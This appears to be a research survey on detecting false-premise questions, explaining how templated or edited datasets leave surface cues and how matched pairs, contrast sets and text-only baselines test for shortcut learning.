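# Surface cues and shortcut learning in models trained on templated false-premise questions

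## False-premise questions and the cues that can replace checking them

A false-premise question assumes something untrue. For example, no date can correctly answer "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" because Zuckerberg had no part in starting Google. The useful reply is to correct the premise. Language models often answer as if the premise were true, even when they can state the relevant fact. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) built 4,004 false-premise questions from facts that Llama-2-13B could state when asked directly. The model answered 24.3% of these questions correctly.

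A model trained to notice false-premise questions may do well on a test without having learned to check premises. If the false-premise questions in the training data share a feature that the ordinary questions lack, the model can learn the feature and ignore the premise. It can then do well on any test whose questions come from the same source.

### What a question assumes

The definition of a premise used here comes from *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), whose dataset, FalseQA, contains false-premise questions written by people. The paper defines a premise as a fact that the questioner treats as common ground with the answerer. It represents facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, and treats a question as a request for the missing part of a triple. "How many eyes does the sun have?" becomes ((sun, has, eye), quantity, ?), where the inner triple is the premise.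 Because that premise is false, nothing can fill the gap. "Does the sun have eyes?" contains the same false triple but only asks whether it is true, so the question assumes nothing false and "No" is a correct answer. A detector therefore has to work out what a question assumes and whether that assumption is true, which takes more than spotting an absurd pairing of words.

Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and they test for it by checking whether it survives when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, asked models (in German) whether the audience did not applaud after Lars Klingbeil gave a speech at the conference of the CDU, a rival party to his own. Despite the "not", the question still presupposes that he gave the speech. The word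 "after" introduces that presupposition, and verbs such as "regret" and "stop" can also introduce presuppositions.

Often no single word in a question marks its premise as false. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected questions from a Reddit forum and found false presuppositions in about a quarter of them. One question asks how martial artists who punch cement blocks avoid breaking their hands, which assumes, without saying so, that the blocks are strong. Two annotators labelled each question and a third settled disagreements, but Yu and colleagues concede that some cases remain debatable. The "correct" labels in data of this kind are therefore somewhat uncertain.

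A question may lack a straight answer for reasons other than a false premise. It may ask for something that a passage omits, it may be a matter of taste ("Was Mozart better than Bach?"), or its answer may not yet be known ("Is there life outside the solar system?"). Many studies pool all of these as unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) drew on 20 datasets, and *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) lists the benchmark's six categories: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, and two sorts of underspecification. Pooling makes sense for measuring whether a model abstains when it should. But a pooled score is a poor measure of premise checking, because a model could recognise a matter of taste from a word like "better" and still give a date when asked when Zuckerberg founded Google. Yu and colleagues also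 dispute the label "unanswerable" for false-premise questions, since correcting the premise is an adequate answer.

### Four kinds of premise detector

A premise detector is anything that judges whether a question's premise is false. The simplest kind to describe is a trained classifier, which labels a question "false premise" or "true premise", usually based on a score. Hu and colleagues trained such classifiers by fine-tuning language models on labelled examples. They also fine-tuned answering models to begin each reply with a verdict, either "tricky question" or "true question", followed by a rebuttal or an answer.

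Prompting needs no training. In *Syn-QA2*, Daswani, Sawant and Kim (2024) asked models whether each question contained a false assumption, yes or no. The answers can be wrong for reasons unrelated to premises. Flan-T5-XXL answered "No" even when asked whether the question was a question at all, and Llama-2-70B answered that nearly every question contained a false assumption. Experimenters can also ask the model the question directly and judge its reply. Sieker and colleagues had annotators sort replies into those that went along with the false premise, those that rejected it, and those too imprecise to tell.

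The remaining kind is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing the question. A probe returns a score without needing a reply from the model. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compares probes with direct prompting on the CREPE questions.

Every model except the prompted one learns from labelled questions, and can learn the wrong thing from them. A prompted model may also have picked up habits in earlier training, and the few examples in its prompt act as a small training set.

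### How templates leave cues

A program can make false-premise questions from a template, which is a fixed sentence pattern with slots. Yuan and colleagues start with a true triple from Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as Einstein's Nobel Prize in Physics of 1921. They replace the object with a wrong one, such as the prize of 1920, and put the result into a pattern such as "PERSON was awarded PRIZE for what specific reason?" This produces "Albert Einstein was awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1920 for what specific reason?" With other laureates, the same pattern would give "Marie Curie was awarded the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912 for what specific reason?" and "Niels Bohr was awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1923 for what specific reason?", both with dates a year late. Recognising the wrong dates requires some knowledge of the prizes, but the words "for what specific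 reason" are enough to distinguish all three questions from ordinary search queries. Yuan and colleagues built their questions to test and analyse models. If someone trained a detector on them and used ordinary queries as the true-premise examples, it could learn to rely on that wording instead of checking the premise.

A surface cue is any property of a question that predicts its label and that a detector can pick up without checking the premise. The most obvious example is fixed wording. The opening word can be enough if most of the false-premise questions start with "Why" and most of the others with "Who". The topic can also be a cue. Yuan and colleagues' two datasets cover only prizes and films, so if they were combined with a general collection, a detector could infer the label from any mention of a prize.

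*Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) separates questions about things that do not exist from questions that assume a false relation between familiar things, such as that drinking water causes cancer. The names of invented things appear rarely or never in the model's training data, so a detector trained on questions about them may learn to flag rare names. It would then dispute sound questions about obscure people and miss false premises about famous names such as Zuckerberg and Google.

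A false premise can also combine names that rarely appear together, and a model could use that improbability as a cue. In *KG-FPQ*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) took facts such as "John Lennon died in New York" and replaced the true object in six ways, some close to the truth (Liverpool, a city with a real link to Lennon) and some wild (the *Mona Lisa*). On yes-or-no questions about art, ten models, including GPT-4 and several of 6 to 14 billion parameters, averaged 69.8% correct when the substitute was of the right type and linked to the subject, and 87.9% when it was of the wrong type and unlinked. The gap is consistent with models relying on word association, but also with models checking facts and catching gross errors more easily. Improbability is also an awkward cue because it carries real information, since things that people seldom mention together are mostly unrelated. The cue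 fails when a surprising premise is true, as in "When did Einstein patent a refrigerator?"

The usual countermeasure is the matched pair, a false-premise question and a true-premise question that have the same form and differ in as few words as possible. Daswani and colleagues made 1,812 such pairs. For one pair, they started from the true triple that Imran Khan is a relative of Aamir Khan, swapped in a similar person, Ranbir Kapoor, and filled the same template ("What is the familial connection between …") with each version. Because the template appears equally often with both labels, its wording cannot predict the label. A swap does not always produce a falsehood, and of 1,953 candidate pairs from Wikidata, 1,165 passed a manual check.

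Questions can follow a template even when no program generates them, because a writer who produces hundreds of questions falls into habits. That writer may now be a language model. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells a model to write natural-sounding questions with subtle false presuppositions on diverse topics. The prompt requires each item to include a correction and four rounds of user pushback, but not a matching question with a true premise. Such a prompt does not prevent the model from favouring one turn of phrase.

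### An earlier case

That worry has a precedent in natural-language inference, where a system is given two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. (The field calls the first sentence the "premise", a different sense from the premise of a question, and the second the "hypothesis".) For a large dataset called SNLI, crowd workers saw the first sentence and wrote the second. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the second sentences alone. It scored 67.0%, although without the first sentence it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34.3%.

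The workers' habits explain this. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody" or "no", or described the people in it as sleeping. The word "cat" was also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Length also helped predict the label, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (roughly, words) were neutral.

This result is old, and the classifier was primitive even by 2018 standards, but the problem persists. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, got 71.9% from the same half of SNLI with RoBERTa, a stronger model. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B write the hypotheses under the crowd workers' instructions, and classifiers that received only the hypothesis reached 86 to 96%.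 GPT-4 had used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as cues for contradiction in SNLI.

The general term "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In premise detection, a shortcut is a rule that uses a surface cue and works only while that cue correlates with the label.

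A high score from half the input proves that a shortcut is available, but not that a model given the whole input takes it. Gururangan and colleagues found some evidence that models do take it. They split the SNLI test set into the examples that the half-input classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models given the whole input scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Reliance on cues would produce such a gap, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is still far above chance.

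Detecting a false premise takes knowledge of the world as well as the question, so the control is a text-only baseline, a weak classifier that sees only the question's words and has little such knowledge. This corresponds to hiding one of the two sentences in natural-language inference, but less exactly, because even a weak classifier can pick up a few facts from its training questions.

### Measuring a detector

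Suppose that a detector judges 100 matched pairs, 200 questions in all, with these invented results.

| | True-premise partner flagged | True-premise partner passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-premise question flagged | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| False-premise question passed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Recall is the share of false-premise questions that the detector flags, here 80%. The false-challenge rate is the share of true-premise questions that it wrongly flags, here 40%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The detector is right on 80 false-premise questions and 60 true-premise questions out of 200 in total, so its accuracy is 70%. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which both verdicts are correct, here 50 of 100, or 50%. This is better than it looks, since tossing a coin for each question would get 25%.

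Recall alone is nearly useless as a measure, because a model can score high by flagging almost every question. On FalseQA, an older OpenAI model (text-davinci-002) with no examples in its prompt caught 98.5% of the false-premise questions, but its accuracy was only 53.2%. The test set has equal numbers of both kinds, so the model must also have flagged about 92% of the sound questions. A model can also miss most false premises while rarely rejecting sound questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a small model that runs on the user's own device, reports that the model abstained on 30.9% of 110 false-premise questions and 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. False challenges harm ordinary users too, and *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak premise checking makes general question answering worse. Accuracy is misleading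 when the two kinds of question are unequal in number. For example, a detector that flagged nothing would score 75% on the CREPE test set.

Detectors that output a score need a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can hide how well the score separates sound questions from false-premise ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* had Qwen2.5-7B rate whether CREPE questions were sound, and the average rating was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for false-premise ones. A cut-off of 0.5 could pass most of both groups, even though the sound questions were rated higher on average. AUROC measures the separation without a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false-premise question gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Counting ties as half gives the detector in the table an AUROC of 0.70. For the direct premise check on CREPE, four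 models had AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.67.

AUROC compares false-premise questions with true-premise questions that need not be their matched partners. On a test set without matched pairs, a detector that has learned only that questions about prizes tend to have false premises can score well above 0.5. An AUROC from such a set therefore means little without a text-only baseline to compare it with.

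## What a matched pair can and cannot rule out

Suppose a test contains 500 false-premise questions and 500 true-premise questions. Every false-premise question has the form "When did X start Y?", and so do 50 of the true-premise ones. A detector that checks only for this form flags all 500 false-premise questions and wrongly flags 50 true-premise ones. Its recall is 100%, its false-challenge rate is 10% and its accuracy is 95%.

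If we replace the 500 true-premise questions with matched partners, "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" is paired with "When did Zuckerberg start Facebook?" All 1,000 questions then have the same opening, and the detector flags every one. Recall stays at 100%, but the false-challenge rate rises to 100%, accuracy falls to 50% and pair accuracy is zero.

### Why shared features cannot separate a pair

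A detector also fails if it uses only features that both members of a pair share. Let F be the false-premise question, T its partner, and s(q) the features the detector uses from a question q, such as its opening, its topic or a name that appears in both questions. If s(F) = s(T), the detector must give F and T the same verdict, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Its accuracy is therefore exactly 50% and its pair accuracy is zero, however complicated its rule.

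A detector that guesses gets some pairs right by luck. Suppose it flags each question independently with probability p. It judges a pair correctly when it flags F and passes T, so its expected pair accuracy is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%, reached at p = 1/2. Its expected accuracy on single questions is 50% for every p. If p varies from pair to pair with the shared features, the expected pair accuracy is an average of such products, so it still cannot exceed 25%. A score based only on shared features is the same for F and T, so the two groups of questions have identical lists of scores and the AUROC is 0.5.

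*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recommends scoring by pairs for sentences that test common sense. The 25% ceiling assumes that the detector judges each question separately. If it sees both questions together and knows that exactly one has a false premise, it can get half the pairs right by guessing.

Accuracy reliably above 50% on a fully paired test therefore means that the detector responds to something that differs within the pairs. This difference could be the truth of the premise or another property of the words that differ.

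### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, explain the value of small edits geometrically. In their account, every possible input is a point in a space, and a complicated boundary separates points whose correct labels differ. A dataset whose writers have habits leaves gaps in this space, and a much simpler boundary can separate the points that remain. Test items from the same source have the same gaps, so the simple boundary scores well on them too.

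Filling every gap is impossible, so the paper proposes filling a small region around individual test items. It defines the local decision boundary around an item x as the set of all inputs within some small distance of x, each with its correct label. A contrast set is a sample from that region, usually of inputs whose labels differ from x's. Since nobody has a good formula for distance between sentences, experts choose the edits by judgement. They might change "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" to "When did Zuckerberg start Facebook?" and "When did Larry Page start Google?" A model passes a set only if it judges every member correctly, and its contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes.

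The researchers built contrast sets for ten existing datasets and tested models that were at or near the state of the art at the time. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% on the original test to 71.1% on the edited items, and it got every item right in 59.0% of the sets. This last measure is stricter than pair accuracy because the BoolQ sets average about five edits each. The film-review sets are pairs, with one edit each. On these, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and it got both reviews right in 77.8% of cases. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, each person on items that others had edited, and their accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points. The edited items were therefore a little harder for people, but on film reviews, for example, people lost 0.4 points while BERT lost 9.6.

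Failing a contrast set shows that a model's decision boundary is wrong near the original item, but passing doesn't show that the boundary is right, because the set tests only a few of the item's neighbours. Gardner and colleagues kept contrast sets out of the training data because a model could learn a new simple boundary from edits made in the same way. A premise detector trained on one half of a paired dataset and tested on the other lacks that protection, since it can learn the editors' habits along with the task.

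### When a single word predicts the label

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature should carry information about the label. If there are two labels, each should have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. They argue that meaning comes from combinations of words. "Amazing" appears in more good film reviews than bad ones, but a competent reader would not classify a review by that word alone, because it may follow "not" or be sarcastic. By this standard, every word that predicts the label is an artifact, even one that seems as legitimate as "amazing".

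The paper models a biased writer as someone who draws items from an unbiased pool and rejects some of them. If a feature appears with the label the writer does not associate with it, the writer discards the item with probability r and draws again. Among the surviving items with that feature, a share 1/(2 − r) then have the label the writer associates with it. The worked example fits this model with r = 0.9. Of the 550 questions that open "When did X start Y?", 500 have false premises, a share of 0.909, which is the share expected if a writer discarded nine in ten questions that had that opening and a true premise.

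To test whether such a share could be luck, the paper computes z = (p̂ − 0.5)/√(0.25/n), where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of items with the feature. For the opening, z is about 19, and anything much above 2 would be unusual by chance. Collecting more data from the same writer does not reduce the bias, but it makes the bias much easier to detect, and perhaps to learn. With a mild bias of r = 0.1, the expected share is 0.526, which gives a z of about 0.5 with 100 occurrences and 5.3 with 10,000.

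Gardner and colleagues then ask when small edits remove such artifacts. They prove that, if certain quantities are independent, edited items are unbiased in only three cases: the original data had no bias, the editor changes every feature, or edits to each feature change the label half the time. Only the last is practical for text. In edited BoolQ questions, the median rate of label change per word was 0.43, and nearly all the words no longer detectably predicted the label. In edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the artifacts looked much the same as before. They warn that human edits cannot realistically meet the proof's independence assumptions, and offer the result as guidance for monitoring a dataset.

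In a set of matched pairs, every edit changes the label. Keeping both members of each pair balances the words they share, but not the words the editor replaced. If editors always repair a false premise by inserting a famous founder, famous founders become a cue that the premise is true. Adding edits that don't change the label would weaken this cue. For example, "When did Tim Cook start Google?" also contains a famous name, but its premise is still false.

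Two replies dispute that every predictive word is a fault. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes between whether a word predicts the label and whether changing the word would change the label. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both appear mostly in positive reviews because the reviewers like pizza. Replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" in "the pizza was amazing" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the link with "pizza" is a classic spurious correlation, and it is more likely to fail in new data. Similarly, changing "When did" to "In which year did" in a founder question leaves the premise unchanged, so any link between that opening and the label is an artifact. Changing "Google" to "Facebook" can change whether the premise is true, so "Google" may deserve some weight even if it is unevenly distributed.

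Eisenstein also shows that a word can be perfectly balanced and still affect the label, and concludes that identifying harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that words on which the label really depends need not be uninformative about the label or irrelevant to it, so neither requirement suits them.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words still leaves combinations of words as cues. Their toy training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears once with each label, yet a model can memorise the four phrases and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing every combination as well would leave the model nothing to learn.

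False-premise questions make this difficulty plain. Cross two founders with two companies:

| | Facebook | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | true premise | false premise |
| Larry Page | false premise | true premise |

Each name appears once with each label, so a rule based on one name gets two of the four questions right. The truth of the premise depends on the combination of names. Balancing the combinations too would require labelling "Zuckerberg started Facebook" as false half the time. A detector could memorise these four combinations during training, so the test needs combinations that were not in the training data.

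### Cues in the edited words

Even a careful one-word edit introduces a word with properties besides making the premise true or false. Suppose a program makes false premises by inserting names drawn at random from a large database. The inserted name is rare in 60% of pairs, the original name is rare in 10%, and the two are independent. A detector that flags rare names, without checking any premises, then has 60% recall and a 10% false-challenge rate. Its accuracy is 75%, and its pair accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, which is more than twice the highest expected pair accuracy of a detector limited to shared features.

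One remedy is to choose substitutes that are about as common as the words they replace. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026), a study of how language models learn verbs, describes grammar tests whose paired sentences use words from comparable frequency ranges in the training text. For premise detection, this would mean replacing one famous company with another. But two names can each be common and still seldom appear together. The graded substitutions that Zhu and colleagues used, from wildly wrong to nearly right, vary how closely the substitute is associated with the subject, but even a near substitute may appear beside the subject less often than the true object does.

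Elazar and colleagues found evidence that cues survive in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of expert-written twin sentences. One twin reads "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", and the other ends in "small". The model must choose what "it" refers to. The writers had tried to pick words like "large" and "small" that go equally well with either noun. Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and had RoBERTa-large choose between the nouns. It got both twins right in 40.4% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing and 79.4% with the full sentences. Some of this success may come from sensible inference, since trophies go into suitcases more often than the reverse. But the fragments in each pair differ in only one word, so the success above chance came from how that word fits the candidate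 answers.

The same caution applies to a model's internal activations. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, pairs statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one statement's activations from the other's cancels their shared topic and form, and the study treats what is left as the truth signal. But the difference must also contain whatever distinguishes "star" from "planet", and only a comparison across many pairs with different edits can average that out.

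A detector may also fail a pair because it lacks the relevant fact. In the same study, Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed 64 of 200 prompts from CounterFact, a public collection of factual statements. If a premise test used such facts, a model of this size would have to guess, or use a cue, on most of the pairs. The study keeps a separate set of 45 pairs about common facts that the model can reproduce. A premise test needs a similar check that the model knows the facts before low pair accuracy can count as evidence of a shortcut.

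### Designs that remove different cues

Researchers can change more than one word, or change which questions go into training. Each design removes some cues and leaves others available.

| Design | Example | Cue removed | Cue that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word edit | "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" and "… start Facebook?" | Opening, topic and all unchanged words | Rarity of the edited word, and how often it appears near the others |
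| Same entity in true and false questions | The four founder questions above | Any one name's link to the label | How often the names appear together |
| Familiarity crossed with truth | Famous and obscure founders, each with true and false premises | The link between rare names and false premises | Association between names, and wording if it differs across the groups |
| Held-out templates | Train on "When did X start Y?", test on "Why did X leave Y?" | Wording specific to the training templates | Topic, rarity and wording common to both templates |
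| Held-out topics | Train on companies, test on films | Topic words and memorised facts from training | Template wording and rarity |

The two-by-two design separates familiarity from truth. An obscure but sound question might be "When did Paul Shipman start the Redhook brewery?", and its false partner could name a brewery he did not found. A detector that only flags rare names would flag every obscure question and pass every familiar one. Its accuracy would be 50% within each level of familiarity, and its false-challenge rate would be 100% for obscure founders and zero for famous ones. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse it. The two-by-two design supports both. The verdict should stay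 the same when an obscure founder replaces a famous one and the premise remains true, but it should reverse when a false premise replaces a true one.

Held-out templates and topics, by contrast, leave the cue in the training data, where the detector may well learn it, and test whether the detector still works without it. The test questions should still come in matched pairs, because a new template could introduce its own cue. Failures on held-out topics are also harder to interpret. A detector that does well on companies and badly on films may have relied on company-related words, or it may lack information about films. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* found a similar pattern. Its models scored well on verb pairs only when the pairs came from the kind of text they were trained on, which the study attributes to real learning of verb patterns specific to each kind of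 text.

### Edited questions and natural ones

Editing a question to fit a pair can make it sound odd. *Would You Ask it that Way?* (2022) examines datasets in which a program generates formal queries and crowd workers rewrite them as questions. Three researchers judged the naturalness of sample questions, rewrote them and recorded their faults, which the study sorted into five kinds. Awkwardness becomes a cue if editing makes only one member of a pair awkward. It cannot be used to tell the members apart if both are equally awkward, though it may still lower the scores of a detector trained on ordinary questions.

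Editors also have habits, and these matter most when models are trained on the edited data. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure in which people change a text only as much as needed to make a different label apply. Models trained on both the original and revised texts appeared to rely less on irrelevant words. However, *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found that training on one kind of edit can make a model worse at handling another kind than training on ordinary examples does. RoBERTa trained on natural-language inference examples in which editors had changed the label by inserting words scored 79.3% on new edits of that kind but 55.0% on edits involving negation. RoBERTa trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69.3% on the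 negation edits.

They explain this with a linear model. If editors change every feature that determines the label, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones. If editors change only some, the unchanged ones look as irrelevant as the spurious features, because they also stay the same while the label changes. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, training on the edited data is worse than training without it when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the real signal. Similarly, a premise detector trained on pairs that only swap the founder could learn to ignore dates. The editors also strengthened an existing cue by using negation even more often for contradictions. On a test in which negation did not signal contradiction, models trained on their edits scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary examples.

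The alternative is to collect both kinds of question from one natural source. Yu and colleagues did this because they expected hand-written false-premise questions to differ significantly from those people really ask. All the questions in their dataset come from the same forum, so a model can't separate the two groups by recognizing an editor's writing. But natural questions don't come in pairs, and people may hold more false beliefs about some topics than others, or phrase their confusions in characteristic ways. A question's wording may therefore still indicate whether its premise is false.

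Natural questions also contain false premises that a small edit cannot easily repair. One forum user asked how anything can move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, mistakenly assuming that both forces act on the same object. Changing one word would not turn this into a sound question about the same thing. In a sample of 50 false-premise questions from the forum, Yu and colleagues classified 22% as assuming a false relationship, often a causal one, between facts. Results from a test built only from one-word edits would be weak evidence of how well a detector handles such questions.

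## How much the question text alone gives away

Natural questions rarely come in matched pairs, so a dataset built from them needs another check for surface cues, usually a text-only baseline.

Researchers train a weak classifier on some of the labelled questions and test it on the rest. The classifier sees only the words of each question, without any passage, search results, or activations and answers from the model under study. It should also have as little knowledge of the world as possible. A bag-of-words classifier comes close to this because it only adds up one learned weight per word, ignoring word order. It cannot check the premise of "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" because a sum of separate word weights cannot represent that the two names are each fine separately but wrong together.

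If the data contain matched pairs, both members of a pair must go on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise the classifier may train on "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", learn that "Zuckerberg" signals a false premise, and then mislabel "When did Zuckerberg start Facebook?" in the test. Such errors lower the score and can hide a real cue.

As in natural-language inference, a high score shows that a cue is available, but not that a given model uses it. Testing that requires removing or reversing the cue and seeing whether the model's verdicts change. A low score is only partly reassuring, since a bag-of-words classifier misses any cue that depends on word order or combinations of words.

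### Choosing the classifier

A stronger classifier finds more surface cues, but it also draws on knowledge, so its score reflects both. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), which audited answers rather than questions, avoided this by giving its classifier only six properties of each answer, including its length, hedging and number of negations. The classifier never received the question, yet it correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions with a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions. Its AUROC was 0.715, which fell to 0.592 without the negation features. On HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and invented answers, the AUROC was 0.973, largely because the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

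Six features like these cannot encode whether an answer is true. Even so, Namjoo and colleagues concede that a negative answer is often appropriate when the question concerns a misconception. They also cite an experiment in which another group fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the answer options alone and got 83% on a revised version of TruthfulQA. That score may come from cues that the six features miss, or from knowledge gained in pretraining of which statement was true. The same uncertainty applies to the score of any question-only baseline built on a pretrained language model.

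### Questions that a document cannot answer

Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained BERT, a small model by present standards, to predict from the question alone whether the accompanying text contained an answer. False premises account for only some of the questions that are unanswerable in this broad sense. One example in their data is a search query about which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, when none did.

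| Dataset | Who wrote the questions | Most common label | Question only | Model that also has the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google users | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | Native speakers of 11 languages | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowd workers reading a paragraph | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

To see which cues revealed the answer, Asai and Choi sampled 50 Natural Questions queries that BERT and the full model had both classified correctly. About a third were too vague or were not valid questions, such as "history of 1st world war in Bangla language". Another 13% contained keywords like "which of the following", which suggest a multiple-choice question with its choices missing. A further 14% needed complex reasoning, often to produce a list or find a maximum, as in "top 10 air defense systems in the world". Annotators could only accept a single paragraph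 as an answer, and such questions seldom have their whole answer in one. These cues come from the dataset's rules about what counts as an answer, not from false premises.

The low figure for SQuAD 2.0 surprised Asai and Choi. They suggested that the crowd workers had made the unanswerable questions so similar to the answerable ones that BERT had few cues to use. The way the dataset was made fits this explanation. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, asked workers to write up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. The researchers also showed the workers existing answerable questions for inspiration. In a sample of 100 of the workers' unanswerable questions, 21% swapped a name, number or date and 20% relied on an antonym.

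But BERT's 63% accuracy makes SQuAD 2.0 seem to have fewer cues in its questions than it does, because always choosing the most common label also scores lower there. BERT's gain over that baseline is 13.0 points, compared with 13.8 on Natural Questions and 12.0 on TyDi QA. BERT removed a smaller share of the baseline's errors on SQuAD 2.0 (26%) than on Natural Questions (34%) or TyDi QA (29%), but the difference is modest. The mix of labels also complicates the comparison. About a third of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions are unanswerable, but half of the development questions are. A classifier trained on the first mix and tested on the second will tend to call too many questions answerable, so its accuracy may understate what it has learned.

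Rajpurkar and colleagues also tried two automatic ways of making unanswerable questions. One paired an existing question with a different paragraph from the same article. The other edited the question by rule, swapping names and numbers for similar ones and other words for their antonyms. Their best system had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 83.0 on data with mismatched paragraphs and 89.6 on data with rule-based edits, but only 67.6 on data with questions that people wrote. The system had access to the paragraph in all three cases, so the questions' wording alone may not explain the gap. But it did best on the rule-based edits, as one would expect if editing by rule leaves regular patterns in the wording.

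Asai and Choi's results also hint at whether a model that is given the article still relies on the question. ETC, which read the Natural Questions articles, has a component that predicts the type of answer, and this component did about as well as BERT did without the article. This could be because the component largely ignored the article, or because the two models made different mistakes at a similar rate.

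### Questions from two sources and from one

Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to make answerable and unanswerable questions alike, but SelfAware takes them from different sources. Researchers often use this dataset to test whether models recognise questions they cannot answer. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected 2,858 candidate unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks and kept the 1,032 that three annotators unanimously judged unanswerable. They took the 2,337 answerable questions from the question-answering datasets SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, using a program to pick those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. This makes the subjects more similar, but a Quora question and a trivia question about the same subject can still differ in style.

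The unanswerable questions studied by Yin and colleagues differ in kind from false-premise questions. In a sample of 100, 27% were completely subjective, 25% lacked scientific consensus, 23% were philosophical, 15% were about an imagined future, and 10% had too many variables to settle, with no category for false premises.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports that a bag-of-words baseline separated 150 answerable from 150 unanswerable SelfAware questions with an AUROC of 0.87. Since individual words largely distinguish the two groups, much of the performance of a hidden-state probe that scores higher on this dataset may come from the same words.

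Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that SelfAware needs only reading comprehension. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" has the same label whichever model or person answers it, and however much they know about mountains. On this view, a classifier that reacts to "do you like" has found something close to the reason the question has no determinate answer. No opening plays that role for false-premise questions, because "When did X start Y?" has a true premise for some names and a false premise for others. The score of 0.87 is therefore a reason for caution about using SelfAware as evidence of premise checking, whether or not the dataset suits its original purpose.

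Researchers still use SelfAware. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains models to abstain, reports only the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions. A model that refused anything phrased as a matter of taste would do well on many of them, and that rate does not measure how many answerable questions the model would also refuse.

CREPE's questions all come from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Annotators read each question alongside its most upvoted comment, discarded questions that were subjective or depended on personal experience, and marked a false premise if the comment identified one. The test questions date from July to December 2019, later than all the training questions.

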